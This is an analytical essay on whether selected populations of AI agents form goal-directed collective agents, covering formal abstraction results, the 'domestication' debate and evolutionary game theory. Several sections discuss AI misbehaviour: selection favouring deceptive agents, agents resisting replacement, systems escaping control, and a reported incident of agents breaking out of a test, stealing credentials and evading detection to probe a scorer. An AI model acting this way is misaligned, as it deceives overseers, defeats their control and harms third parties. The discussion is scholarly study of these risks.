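Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the argument that Kenton and colleagues left out. They call a group a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Many philosophers require more, for example that the members have some idea of what their collaborators are thinking. Jørgensen and colleagues' requirement concerns only behaviour, but they make it precise.

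They start with a single agent. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. An agent responds rationally to a utility function U if its policy gives the highest expected utility available in every context, where the context includes the other agents' policies and the way the environment works. In symbols, for every context c,

policy in c ∈ argmaxₛ E[U | s, c]

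where s ranges over the policies the agent could adopt. An agent that happens to choose well today but wouldn't adjust if the rewards changed fails this test. The authors call an agent non-trivial if, in addition, there are at least two contexts in which it would behave differently.

The next step is to compare a detailed model of the group with a simple model that may contain only one agent. This requires a translation from outcomes in the detailed model to outcomes in the simple one, and another translation for interventions, which are changes that somebody makes to the system from outside. The simple model is a valid abstraction if it doesn't matter whether one intervenes in the detailed model and then translates the result, or translates the intervention and makes it in the simple model:

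P(translated outcome | intervention) in the detailed model = P(outcome | translated intervention) in the simple model

This has to hold for every intervention that has a translation, as well as when nobody intervenes. A model that matches the group's past behaviour but predicts wrongly when someone changes the rewards is not a valid abstraction. An abstraction is called strong if every intervention in the simple model also corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.

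Their Proposition 17 states that a model with one reward-seeking agent is a strong abstraction of the actor and the critic. In their version, an action leads to one of two states, and each state has some chance of producing a reward of 1. Let sₐ be the chance that action a leads to state 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1. The critic makes its expected error as small as possible by predicting

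Q(a) = (1 − sₐ) × r₀ + sₐ × r₁

This is the expected reward from action a. The actor chooses the action with the higher Q, so it makes the same choice as a single agent comparing expected rewards directly. The match holds for any values of s and r, which is why the simple model still works when someone changes them.

The one-agent model doesn't predict the pair's behaviour under every possible change. It contains no critic, and Jørgensen and colleagues give no translation for interventions on the critic. If someone freezes the critic and then swaps the rewards, the one-agent model predicts left while the pair goes on choosing right. The pair therefore counts as a reward-seeking agent only for a certain range of interventions. The model also describes the pair after both parts have finished adjusting, so it would have been wrong just after the swap in the worked example. Jørgensen and colleagues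 note that their models don't naturally cover learning. This matters for selected populations, which can take many rounds to adjust or may cycle without ever settling.

Having the same goal doesn't necessarily make two agents a collective agent. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if both agents are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may remain there, and the one-agent model would predict the wrong outcome. The model becomes valid if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. The actor and the critic do form a collective agent, even though their goals differ.

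### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Real groups will rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how close a match can be. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility has the form

a × q − b × q² − d × Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. Citizens differ in a, b and d, so they disagree about the best level. The researchers then lowered some citizens' a, as a tax or a campaign might do, and calculated how the countries' pollution would change.

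The one-agent model leaves out the citizens and treats each country as an agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how a change in the citizens changes the country's utility function. They tested it on 500 new interventions and compared it with a baseline that always predicted that pollution would stay at its pre-intervention level.

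They did this for three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, it picks the median vote. Under a random dictator, it follows the preferences of a randomly chosen citizen.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
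|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mainly a check that the method works. If a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and those utilities all have the same form, then the sum has that form too. The one-agent model is therefore exact in principle, and the remaining error comes from the learning. The median voting result is more informative, because no such formula guaranteed that the model would fit.

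Under the random dictator rule, the country behaves on any given draw exactly as one person would want, so it looks like a perfect agent. The next draw may put somebody else in charge, and the country then pursues something different. Much of the error probably comes from not knowing who will be chosen, since the baseline is also far worse here than under the other rules. The paper concludes that a translation for this rule is difficult to learn, which is weaker than showing that none exists.

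The simulation is meant as a proof of concept and is deliberately simple rather than realistic. Its citizens are formulas, and none of them leaves copies or drops out, so it doesn't test selection. But it shows that whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on the rule for combining its members' preferences, even when the members stay the same.

### A population of fixed policies

Proposition 16 bears more directly on selection, because it describes groups that can't be collective agents in any interesting sense. It assumes that every member's policy is fixed, meaning that it stays the same in every context, that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the group, and that translating the group's observations loses no information. Under these conditions, the agent in the one-agent model is not a non-trivial agent. This is because the members follow the same policies in any two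 contexts, so the group responds to the same observations in the same way, and the one-agent model has to match it.

The proposition suggests that if every member of a selected population has a fixed policy, any change in how the population behaves in a new context must come from a change in its make-up. The proposition isn't about selection, so this is an inference from it and not a result in the paper.

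In a population version of the left-and-right example, half of a large population always chooses left and half always chooses right. The reward is 1 for left and 3 for right, and each agent leaves as many copies as its reward. By the replicator equation, the share choosing right rises from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%. If the rewards then swap, the share falls back to 90%, 75% and 50%, and after three more rounds it is 4%. The population shifts toward the choice with the higher reward, as the actor and the critic did, although no agent changes its choice. If someone stops the copying before the rewards swap, the population stays at 96% right, much as the actor stayed with right when the critic froze.

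The population also has the same problem as an actor that never tries left. In a group of twenty, 4% is less than one agent, so the variant that chooses left may have died out by the time left becomes the better choice. The group then can't recover until a new variant appears.

If a population of this kind is a collective agent, that agent has to include whatever copies and removes its members. The twenty agents in the arithmetic market would not qualify by themselves, but they might together with the program that replaces bankrupt agents. This fits Kenton and colleagues' point that a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

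The inference is clearest when the members can't find out what earns money. A language model with fixed internal settings still behaves differently after reading different messages, so if the members could read a new price list, the population might respond before anyone had copied or removed a member.

### The objection that prediction is too cheap

Dennett's critics have long worried that his standard counts too many things as intentional systems. As Stephen Stich points out in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. A thermostat seems to qualify, since we can say that it closed the switch because it thought the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and believed that closing the switch would help.

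One reply is to ask whether the intentional stance does better than the alternatives. Dennett sometimes wrote of systems whose behaviour the stance predicts most efficiently, and a thermostat's behaviour can be predicted just as briefly by describing its switch. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for a goal that unifies different behaviours. An animal may seek food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. An account of its physiology might reveal nothing that these behaviours have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" covers them all. By this standard, a colony that found new ways round obstacles when building its mound would have a stronger claim to a goal than one that built in only one way, in response to only one signal.

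The problem is sharper in Jørgensen and colleagues' mathematics. If a utility function assigns the same number to every outcome, every policy maximizes it, so everything responds rationally to it, including the rock in the pipe. No observation could count against the claim that the rock is an agent with this utility function.

The paper accepts this and replies that a constant utility function makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantive ones. The non-triviality condition is meant to exclude such empty cases by requiring an agent to behave differently in at least two contexts. It excludes both the rock and a population of fixed policies whose make-up never changes.

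The condition admits some things that a constant utility function fits. A weathervane that turns freely in a dry climate and rusts solid in a wet one follows a different rule in each, so it meets the formal definition of a non-trivial agent with constant utility. To exclude it, one must also ask how much behaviour the proposed utility function rules out. The country model rules out more, because it assumes a utility function of a particular form and then predicts how much each country will pollute after an intervention. Those predictions can be wrong, as they were for countries ruled by a random dictator.

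## The view that selected AI systems want nothing

Cocker spaniels have floppy ears and fluffy fur because people bred from the dogs they found cute. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich (2025) think the breeders' tastes already explain these traits, so it is misleading, though not strictly wrong, to say that the spaniels' genes manipulate breeders into copying them. They take a similar view of AI systems. If a company copies its most helpful agents, it will have more helpful agents, and there is no need to suppose that the agents were trying to bring this about.

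Someone who holds this view can accept that selection moves a population in a steady direction, and even that one could predict where it goes by treating it as a single agent. But they deny that the population or anything in it wants to get there.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich were replying to Hendrycks, who expects competition to favour selfish AI systems. They agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding and the market for most consumer products can too. They think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only Lewontin's conditions to show that AI systems are under selection, but his evidence that natural selection tends to produce selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection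 because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept that the difference doesn't affect whether a population is evolving, but they think it does affect which traits the population ends up with.

They describe the difference using Darwinian spaces, an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each population is placed along several dimensions, instead of being classed as either evolving by natural selection or not. One is how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes to a variant usually make only small differences to its fitness. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Most wild animals and plants are close to the paradigm case of natural selection, while most computer viruses are far from it because they copy themselves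 without varying.

AI development also differs from the paradigm case. A wild animal gets nearly all its genes from its parents, whereas a developer can take a technique from a rival's open-source release, so lines of descent mix. Developers can also replace a design completely instead of changing it gradually. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation by deciding what to try, and selection by deciding what to keep. Directing selection has the larger effect. Even if mutations were random, a breeder who kept only the gentlest puppies would end up with gentle dogs.

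A breeder who directs selection may still not get the result they wanted. Pilgrim and colleagues wrote every payment rule in the arithmetic market, but accuracy collapsed when they charged for length. Darwin called such cases unconscious selection, in which people change a breed simply by favouring certain animals. In much of AI selection, people may likewise choose the criterion but not all of its effects.

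### Dogs, crops and airlines

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. They count a population as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have been thoroughly domesticated so far. Humans developed GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4, for example, rather than leaving models to compete and reproduce on their own.

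Selection under domestication can be severe without producing selfishness. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Other owners have bred dogs to fight. An army could likewise select AI systems for lethality, and the systems would still count as domesticated. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

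Biologists disagree about what domestication is. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control alone, and that no earlier definition reliably separates them from other species. This makes the word awkward to rely on, but the argument depends only on the fact that people decide which AI systems get copied.

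Müller, Steels and Szathmáry raised a more serious worry, that breeding for ability may also breed for escape. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), an essay also published in Quillette, Boudry answers with the example of chess programs. Developers have selected these for strength for decades, and the programs now easily beat the best grandmasters, but they are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and use other people's computers, because skill at chess wouldn't help a program escape even if it wanted to.

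Müller and his co-authors also doubt that AI has a breeder in the required sense. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify openly available models, and a platform might select for engagement after the original developer had selected for docility. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops had thousands of breeders too, many of whom hardly thought about what they were doing. He expects a variety of breeders to make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type. That seems right if the breeders want different things, as people who keep sheepdogs and lapdogs do. But if nearly all customers prefer the cheapest agent that finishes the job, having thousands of customers only makes the selection pressure more consistent.

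Boudry and Friederich look to other risky technologies for evidence of how competition affects safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would make nuclear power less safe, but it became one of the safest sources per unit of energy. Regulation helped make both industries safer.

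They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. A reactor has a fairly small number of well-understood ways to fail, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand the inside of a reactor much better than that of a neural network. Customers may also put less selection pressure on AI agents to be safe. Airline passengers have a strong reason to avoid unsafe airlines because they are on the plane, but an AI agent's customers may never feel the harm it does to other people and could keep paying for it.

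### Deception that nobody intended

If an AI system understood what its breeders were looking for, it could pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich call such a system situationally aware, meaning that it has some conception of what it is, how people trained it, and how it affects the world. They would call it selfish if its continued existence were one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. They agree that a selfish and situationally aware system would try to subvert its domestication. But they think the argument risks being circular, because the system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness.

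They add that a properly Darwinian version of the story would need deception to build up over many generations. Each generation would be slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers would have to fail at every stage to select effectively against this. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

Misleading behaviour could build up in a population without any selfishness. Suppose testers score agents on how useful their work looks. An honest variant does 10 units of useful work and scores 10. A misleading variant does only 8 units but presents them so well that it scores 12. If agents leave copies in proportion to their scores, the ratio of misleading to honest agents grows by a factor of 12/10 = 1.2 every round, and the misleading variant goes from 1% of the population to more than half in 26 rounds. The average amount of useful work falls from almost 10 units towards 8. If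 the testers could measure useful work directly, the honest variant would win.

Now suppose that the developers catch a fraction q of the misleading agents and delete them before they leave copies. The misleading variant's fitness becomes

12 × (1 − q)

This is greater than 10 only if q is below 1/6, so catching about 17% of the misleading agents would be enough to stop the variant from spreading. In this example, developers don't need to be very vigilant, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But a new variant that is harder to catch could start the process again.

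*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models this kind of process with beliefs instead of whole agents. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how well it does on a test, and a true value, which is the impact it will actually have. The simulations show how repeated alignment testing can cause deceptive beliefs to take over a population completely. This is a possible mechanism for the gradual build-up, although a simulation can't show how quickly real developers would notice and respond.

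The misleading variant has no motive in either example. Its share grows because testers reward the way it presents its work, much as spaniels became common because people liked their ears. Boudry accepts that evolution can produce effective deception that no one intends, but he thinks deceptive behaviour currently lowers a model's fitness because AI companies retrain models that show it.

### Two meanings of "goal"

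In *What Does AI Want?* (July 2026), Boudry argued that much of the fear about AI comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. The goals of evolved creatures are bundles of drives that persist across situations and are tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive. The goals of software are narrow targets that depend on the context and involve no self. A chess program picks moves to win the current game but does nothing to arrange another game or prevent its own deletion, and a language model does nothing until someone prompts it.

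Boudry disagrees with people who attribute drives to AI systems because doing so helps to predict them. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, defended the practice on these grounds and added that developers inside the leading companies also talk this way. Boudry thinks the group missed the point of its critic, Séb Krier of Google, who had questioned the assumption that an AI system is a single entity with its own drives. A system might have no coherent set of drives even though attributing motives to it sometimes helps to predict its next action.

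Some of Boudry's readers thought recent developments were making his distinction outdated. One pointed out that chatbots have given way to agents that pursue goals over longer and longer periods, and expected agents with a fairly stable identity to follow soon. Another cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This reader thought the agents showed functional self-preservation when they stole credentials and evaded detection.

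METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, they had the kind of narrow target Boudry describes, and they broke into another company's systems to pursue it. The incident is therefore compatible with his claim that such systems lack the drives of animals. But it also shows that lacking those drives offers little protection, because an agent with a narrow target can still do a great deal that nobody asked for.

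### Whose copies are at stake?

Boudry argues that a system's deception serves interests of its own only if there is a "locus of interest", something whose future survival is at stake in a feedback loop of differential replication. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone. But genes for better markings leave more copies, so Boudry says that the genes have interests, though no conscious intentions. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his view, a lie it produces only looks like deception, just as a model that professes undying love only looks as if it is in love.

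In the arithmetic market, a single run of the model reads a problem, writes an answer and ends, and no answer can make that run last longer. The underlying model has nothing to gain or lose from selection either, because every agent uses it, including the replacements.

The prompts are different, because the program copies them according to what their agents earn. Suppose three agents go bankrupt in one round. The program then picks a parent three times from the five most profitable survivors, so each of those five prompts gets 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 new copies on average, while the prompt in sixth place gets none. The program also rewords each copy, so the exact sentences don't last, but an instruction that survives rewording can, such as one to keep answers short. A line of prompts that carry such an instruction has something at stake, because its future copies depend on what its members earn. The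 line therefore seems to meet Boudry's demand, even though no single run does.

Boudry might object that he means the survival of a cohesive agent, which a family of similar prompts isn't. But he regards genes as the ultimate locus of interest, and a gene for wing markings isn't cohesive in that way either, since its copies are spread across thousands of moths. He might also object that the market is a case of domestication because the researchers set the payments. But breeding involves the same kind of feedback loop as selection in the wild, because whether a cocker spaniel's genes are copied depends on what breeders like.

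If genes can pass the test, passing it can't show that something wants anything. The test shows what benefits from selection, which may be a string of DNA or an instruction in a prompt, but not whether anything is seeking that benefit. The lineage in the arithmetic market therefore has an interest only in the weak sense that a gene does.

This argument is also in some tension with Boudry's remarks about retraining. If AI companies select against deceptive models in later releases, the future of a line of models depends partly on how its members deceive. Deception that the company notices would count against the line, but deception that customers enjoy without noticing might count in its favour. The two claims are consistent if Boudry's point about propagation applies only to a single deployed copy. But selection works over many copies, and a line can benefit from a copy's behaviour even when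 that behaviour makes no difference to the copy itself.

### What machine learning selects

Boudry's case draws on the researcher Eric Drexler, who developed a similar view independently. When people first discussed advanced AI, they had little to base their ideas on except human thinking. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) urged them to reconsider, using what they had since learned from real systems. His essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, contrasts the picture of AI as a creature with its own aims with the picture of AI as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

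He argues that the two pictures differ because evolution and machine learning select at different levels. Evolution selects whole organisms. An animal that fails to stay alive and reproduce passes nothing on, so all animal abilities developed in bodies that had to survive. In machine learning, gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors on training tasks, while researchers choose the architectures, data and training procedures that give useful results. None of this rewards a system for persisting.

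Failure also has different effects in the two cases, since a dead animal contributes nothing further to its species, while a poor setting of a model's parameters provides information about which way to adjust them. Drexler also points out that it is often unclear what counts as the individual in AI. One AI product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each. Many copies of a system can share updates based on what all of them have encountered, so knowledge accumulates even though no particular copy persists.

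Drexler accepts that AI systems can act in goal-directed ways, and even try to preserve themselves. They can learn these patterns from human writing, and some kinds of training or design could strengthen the patterns. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on choices that people could make differently. Foundational agency is the kind that animals have, in which survival organises everything else. Learning to win a game doesn't in itself teach an AI system to want to play often, or at all.

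His argument works best for how a model is made, but selection among finished agents adds another stage. In the arithmetic market, whole agents stay or go depending on what they earn. In other settings, selection could also favor agents that are harder to replace. Suppose two agents do equally good work, but one also discourages its users from trying alternatives. If users have a 10% chance each month of replacing the ordinary agent and a 5% chance of replacing the other, the agents last 10 and 20 months on average. A population selected by these users would come to contain more agents that resist replacement, whether or not any of them cared about being replaced.

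Drexler would probably see this as an instance of his main worry, selection for pleasing people. Developers select social media algorithms to hold people's attention, and algorithms that do so can cause addiction and polarisation. He thinks such harms may be more insidious than a rogue AI, because they come from succeeding at a measure that people chose.

Drexler also argues that people who fear AI creatures have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that all sufficiently capable systems will become dangerous agents, while he needs to show only that some designs won't. That is a fair reply to someone who says safe designs are impossible, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks, who can grant that they exist and still expect less constrained designs to outcompete them. To answer him, Drexler would have to show that safe designs do about as well in the market.

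### The exchange in PNAS

On 2 July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published *Domesticated, not feral*, a short commentary in which Boudry condensed his case that AI systems remain under human breeding. In a reply published the same day, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry countered that people will inevitably have to evaluate complex evolvable AI by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour, because they won't understand what is going on inside.

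Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk. But he points out that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. He and Friederich had already compared opaque AI systems to crops, which occasionally surprised their breeders. Some potato varieties, for instance, became poisonous when a dormant gene switched back on.

The comparison is reassuring only if behaviour during selection is a good guide to behaviour afterwards. With dogs it usually is, since a puppy doesn't know what the breeder is looking for. A situationally aware AI system might know what it is being selected for, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say. And if a standing drive and a narrow target produce the same behaviour in every test, neither side of the argument about goals can use the results to show whether a system has animal-like drives.

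The reply also said that deception already emerges from training and could soon give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry answered that without a locus of interest this is only the appearance of deception, though he conceded that the appearance can be worrying enough. Much of the practical worry remains, because a false report can mislead an engineer whether or not the model that wrote it had an interest in misleading anyone.

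Their other disagreements were about policy. Müller and his co-authors appealed to the precautionary principle, which Boudry thinks gives too little weight to the harm of going without a technology. He blames its use against nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he supports one of their main proposals, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

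### AI systems that copy themselves

He supports the ban because the view that selected AI systems want nothing applies only to some kinds of selection. Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich would expect animal-like agency to emerge if AI systems reproduced without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by having millions of robots fight for control of a walled factory, which the winners use to make more of themselves. A rogue actor might set up something similar on purpose, or AI systems might escape through human error.

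Even if AI systems escaped human control, selection among them would not necessarily be blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors, as a breeder plans a litter. That could be extremely dangerous, but Boudry and Friederich would not attribute the danger to natural selection.

It can be hard to tell how close a system is to reproducing without people setting the criteria. Müller and his co-authors think the Darwin Gödel Machine comes close. It is a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry disagrees, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores on coding tests that people chose. He contrasts it with Tierra, a simulated environment where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there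 without anyone selecting for them. Unlike Tierra's programs, the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine deliberately rewrite their own code, but people still decide what counts as success.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably start to reproduce in the wild at some point, by accident or through malice. He doesn't expect this to end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without either winning for good, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions one exception, the large animals that humans hunted to extinction, but expects wild AI systems to face competition from domesticated ones. One reader added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI systems that escaped might likewise keep much of their docility at first.

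How long the bred traits lasted would depend on how fast the AI systems reproduced and how many generations it took for wild traits to replace them. Boudry has said that thousands of generations of blind selection could produce a desire for dominance, and elsewhere he speaks of millions. If AI systems copied themselves once an hour, a thousand generations would take about six weeks, and a million would take 114 years.

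## When scoring by peers pushes a population in one direction

All three views begin with a population that moves steadily towards some outcome. Selection usually moves a population this way if each agent's score depends only on its own work. If agents score one another, the population may instead get stuck in an unexpected state or cycle through the same states, depending on the payoffs.

When agents meet in random pairs and are copied according to their payoffs, a variant's fitness is its average payoff against the agents it might meet, so it depends on the current mix of agents. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) compares selection to movement over a landscape whose height is fitness. The landscape is fixed if selection is constant, but if fitness depends on the mix, which is called frequency-dependent selection, the population changes the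 landscape as it moves. *Evolutionary Games* explains that a variant can spread because it does well, and so create a mix in which other variants do better.

### Why mean fitness can fall

The continuous replicator equation leads to a simple formula for how mean fitness changes:

rate of change of W̄ = variance of W + average rate of change of W

The variance and the average both weight each variant by its share. The variance measures how much the variants' fitnesses differ. It is never negative, and it is the gain in mean fitness from fitter variants replacing less fit ones. The last term is the average change in the variants' own fitnesses as the mix of opponents changes. If fitnesses are constant, this term is zero, so mean fitness can only rise or stay level. Under scoring by peers, the term can be negative enough to outweigh the variance, and mean fitness then falls.

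Biologists have long disagreed about whether selection maximises anything. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) reports that the idea has a bad reputation in population genetics, but that biologists in other fields still commonly think of organisms as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) concluded in *When Does Evolution Optimise?* that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between evolution and the environment is particularly simple. Three small games show what can happen when it is more complicated.

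### A game of common interest

Suppose agents exchange data in one of two formats, and each agent always uses the same one. If both agents in a pair use format A, each gets 2. If both use B, each gets 1. If they use different formats, neither gets anything. With x for the share of agents using A, the fitnesses are

W(A) = 2x

W(B) = 1 − x

Format A is fitter only if more than a third of the population already uses it. If 30% use it, its fitness is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, so over five rounds its share falls to 27%, 21%, 13%, 4% and 0.4%, even though everyone would be better off if they all used A. If 40% use A at the start, the whole population ends up using it.

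Mean fitness never falls in either case, because the two agents in a pair always earn the same amount, and anything that helps one helps the other. This makes the two terms in the formula for mean fitness equal, so mean fitness rises at a rate of twice the variance. It rises from 0.67 towards 1 in the population that settles on B, and from 0.68 towards 2 in the one that settles on A.

Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, shows that average payoffs rise in every random matching game where both players get the same payoff. But he notes that such games can have several stable outcomes, and a stable outcome may not be the one with the highest payoff. In the format game, mean fitness is 1 when everyone uses B, falls to 0.67 when a third use A, and rises to 2 when everyone uses A. Selection alone won't move the population from B to A, because mean fitness would have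 to fall first.

Chance might move the population from B to A. Nowak and colleagues consider finite populations in which agents occasionally switch variants at random. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the variant with the higher sum of payoffs against A and B is more common in the long run. Here A's sum is 2 + 0 = 2 and B's is 0 + 1 = 1, so A is more common in the long run, although a large population could be stuck on B for a very long time first.

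The more rewarding convention doesn't always have this advantage. Suppose agents using B can partly read format A and get 1.5 from a partner using it, while the partner still gets nothing. B's total is then 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and B is more common in the long run, even though everyone would get twice as much if all used A instead of B. Restricting who meets whom can give A the advantage again. If each agent deals only with three neighbours, and those neighbours compete to replace it when it dies, payoffs from partners using the same format count double, at least when payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. A's total becomes 2 × 2 + 0 = 4 and B's becomes 1.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5.

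### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. With p for the share of cooperators,

W(cooperate) = 3p

W(defect) = 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defectors always have a fitness 1 + p higher than cooperators, where p is the share of cooperators. But mean fitness is 1 + 3p − p², which falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects. As defectors spread, everyone becomes worse off, including the defectors.

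| Round | Share of cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is 0.56, so selection would raise mean fitness at a rate of 0.56 if each variant's payoffs stayed the same. But as cooperators become rarer, both variants meet fewer of them. This lowers mean fitness at a rate of 1.31, for a net fall of 0.75.

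This population moves toward universal defection. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* notes that this is not the best outcome for the group, but once defection is common, no rare alternative can invade. Biologists call such a strategy evolutionarily stable. A few cooperators added to a population of defectors would shrink as a share of it. The result can change if agents meet repeatedly or if cooperators are more likely to meet one another.

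A population can also settle on a mixture of variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hawks, which fight over a resource until one is injured, and doves, which retreat. Suppose the resource is worth 2 and an injury costs 4. Two hawks then get −1 each on average, a hawk gets 2 against a dove, which gets nothing, and two doves get 1 each. These payoffs are added to some basic fitness, since no agent can leave a negative number of copies. Hawks do better than doves until they make up half the population, and worse beyond that, so the population moves towards an even split. The average payoff there is 0.5, half of what a population of doves would earn. The population returns to this ratio after a disturbance, provided both variants survive, although no hawk or dove is trying to maintain it.

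### Rock-paper-scissors

Now suppose there are three variants. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. A win scores 2 points, a tie 1 and a loss 0. The two players' scores always add up to 2, so mean fitness is always 1 and can't be used to tell where the population is going.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 62% | 18% |
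| 9 | 11% | 6% | 83% |
| 13 | 80% | 0.5% | 19% |

Rock's early lead helps paper spread, which then helps scissors. Once scissors make up most of the population, rock recovers. The population doesn't settle at the equilibrium of a third each. In the continuous version of the equation, it circles this point forever, returning to its original mix each time. In discrete rounds, each swing is larger than the last. A population of twenty would probably have lost its last paper agent by round 10, and rock would then have taken over. With a different starting mix or different luck, another variant might have won.

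*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) reports that the outcome of the continuous version depends on the payoffs. If a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, compared with a tie, the population spirals in towards equal shares. If a win adds less, the population spirals outwards, and is almost all one variant for a time, then almost all another. With four variants, simulations can be chaotic. The paper also reports, more generally, that every reasonable process of adjustment fails in some games to reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

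### A hill that selection climbs

Why do populations settle in the format game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not in rock-paper-scissors? Imagine giving every possible mix of agents a number, as a map gives every place a height. Suppose that replacing a few agents of one variant with agents of another raises the number whenever the new variant is fitter, by an amount proportional to the difference in fitness. The numbers then form a potential function. In symbols, a function f of the variants' shares is a potential if

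∂f/∂xᵢ = Wᵢ

for every variant i, where xᵢ is its share. Fitter variants gain share, so selection always moves the population uphill on this map. A population that only goes uphill can't come back to a mix it has left, so it can't cycle. Sandholm shows that this is true of any process in which growth rates correlate positively with payoffs, and not just of the replicator equation.

In the format game, the potential is half the mean fitness, so climbing it makes everyone better off. But a potential needn't measure anything that agents earn. For the prisoner's dilemma, one potential is

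f = 3 − p − p²/2

As the population moves from full cooperation to full defection, the potential rises from 1.5 to 3 while mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. Sandholm points out that any game with only two variants has a potential, provided that payoffs change smoothly with the variants' shares of the population. A population of two variants therefore can't cycle under the continuous equation, though it can still end up in a bad state.

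Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. Suppose a population is all rock and paper gradually replaces it. Paper is fitter than rock at every step, so a potential would have to rise throughout. It would have to rise again as scissors replaced paper, and again as rock replaced scissors. The population would then be back where it started but with a higher potential, which is impossible because a potential has only one value for each population.

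Hofbauer and Sigmund give a test that catches such loops. Write a(X, Y) for the payoff to X against Y. For games between pairs, their test requires that for every three variants,

a(X, Y) + a(Y, Z) + a(Z, X) = a(Y, X) + a(Z, Y) + a(X, Z)

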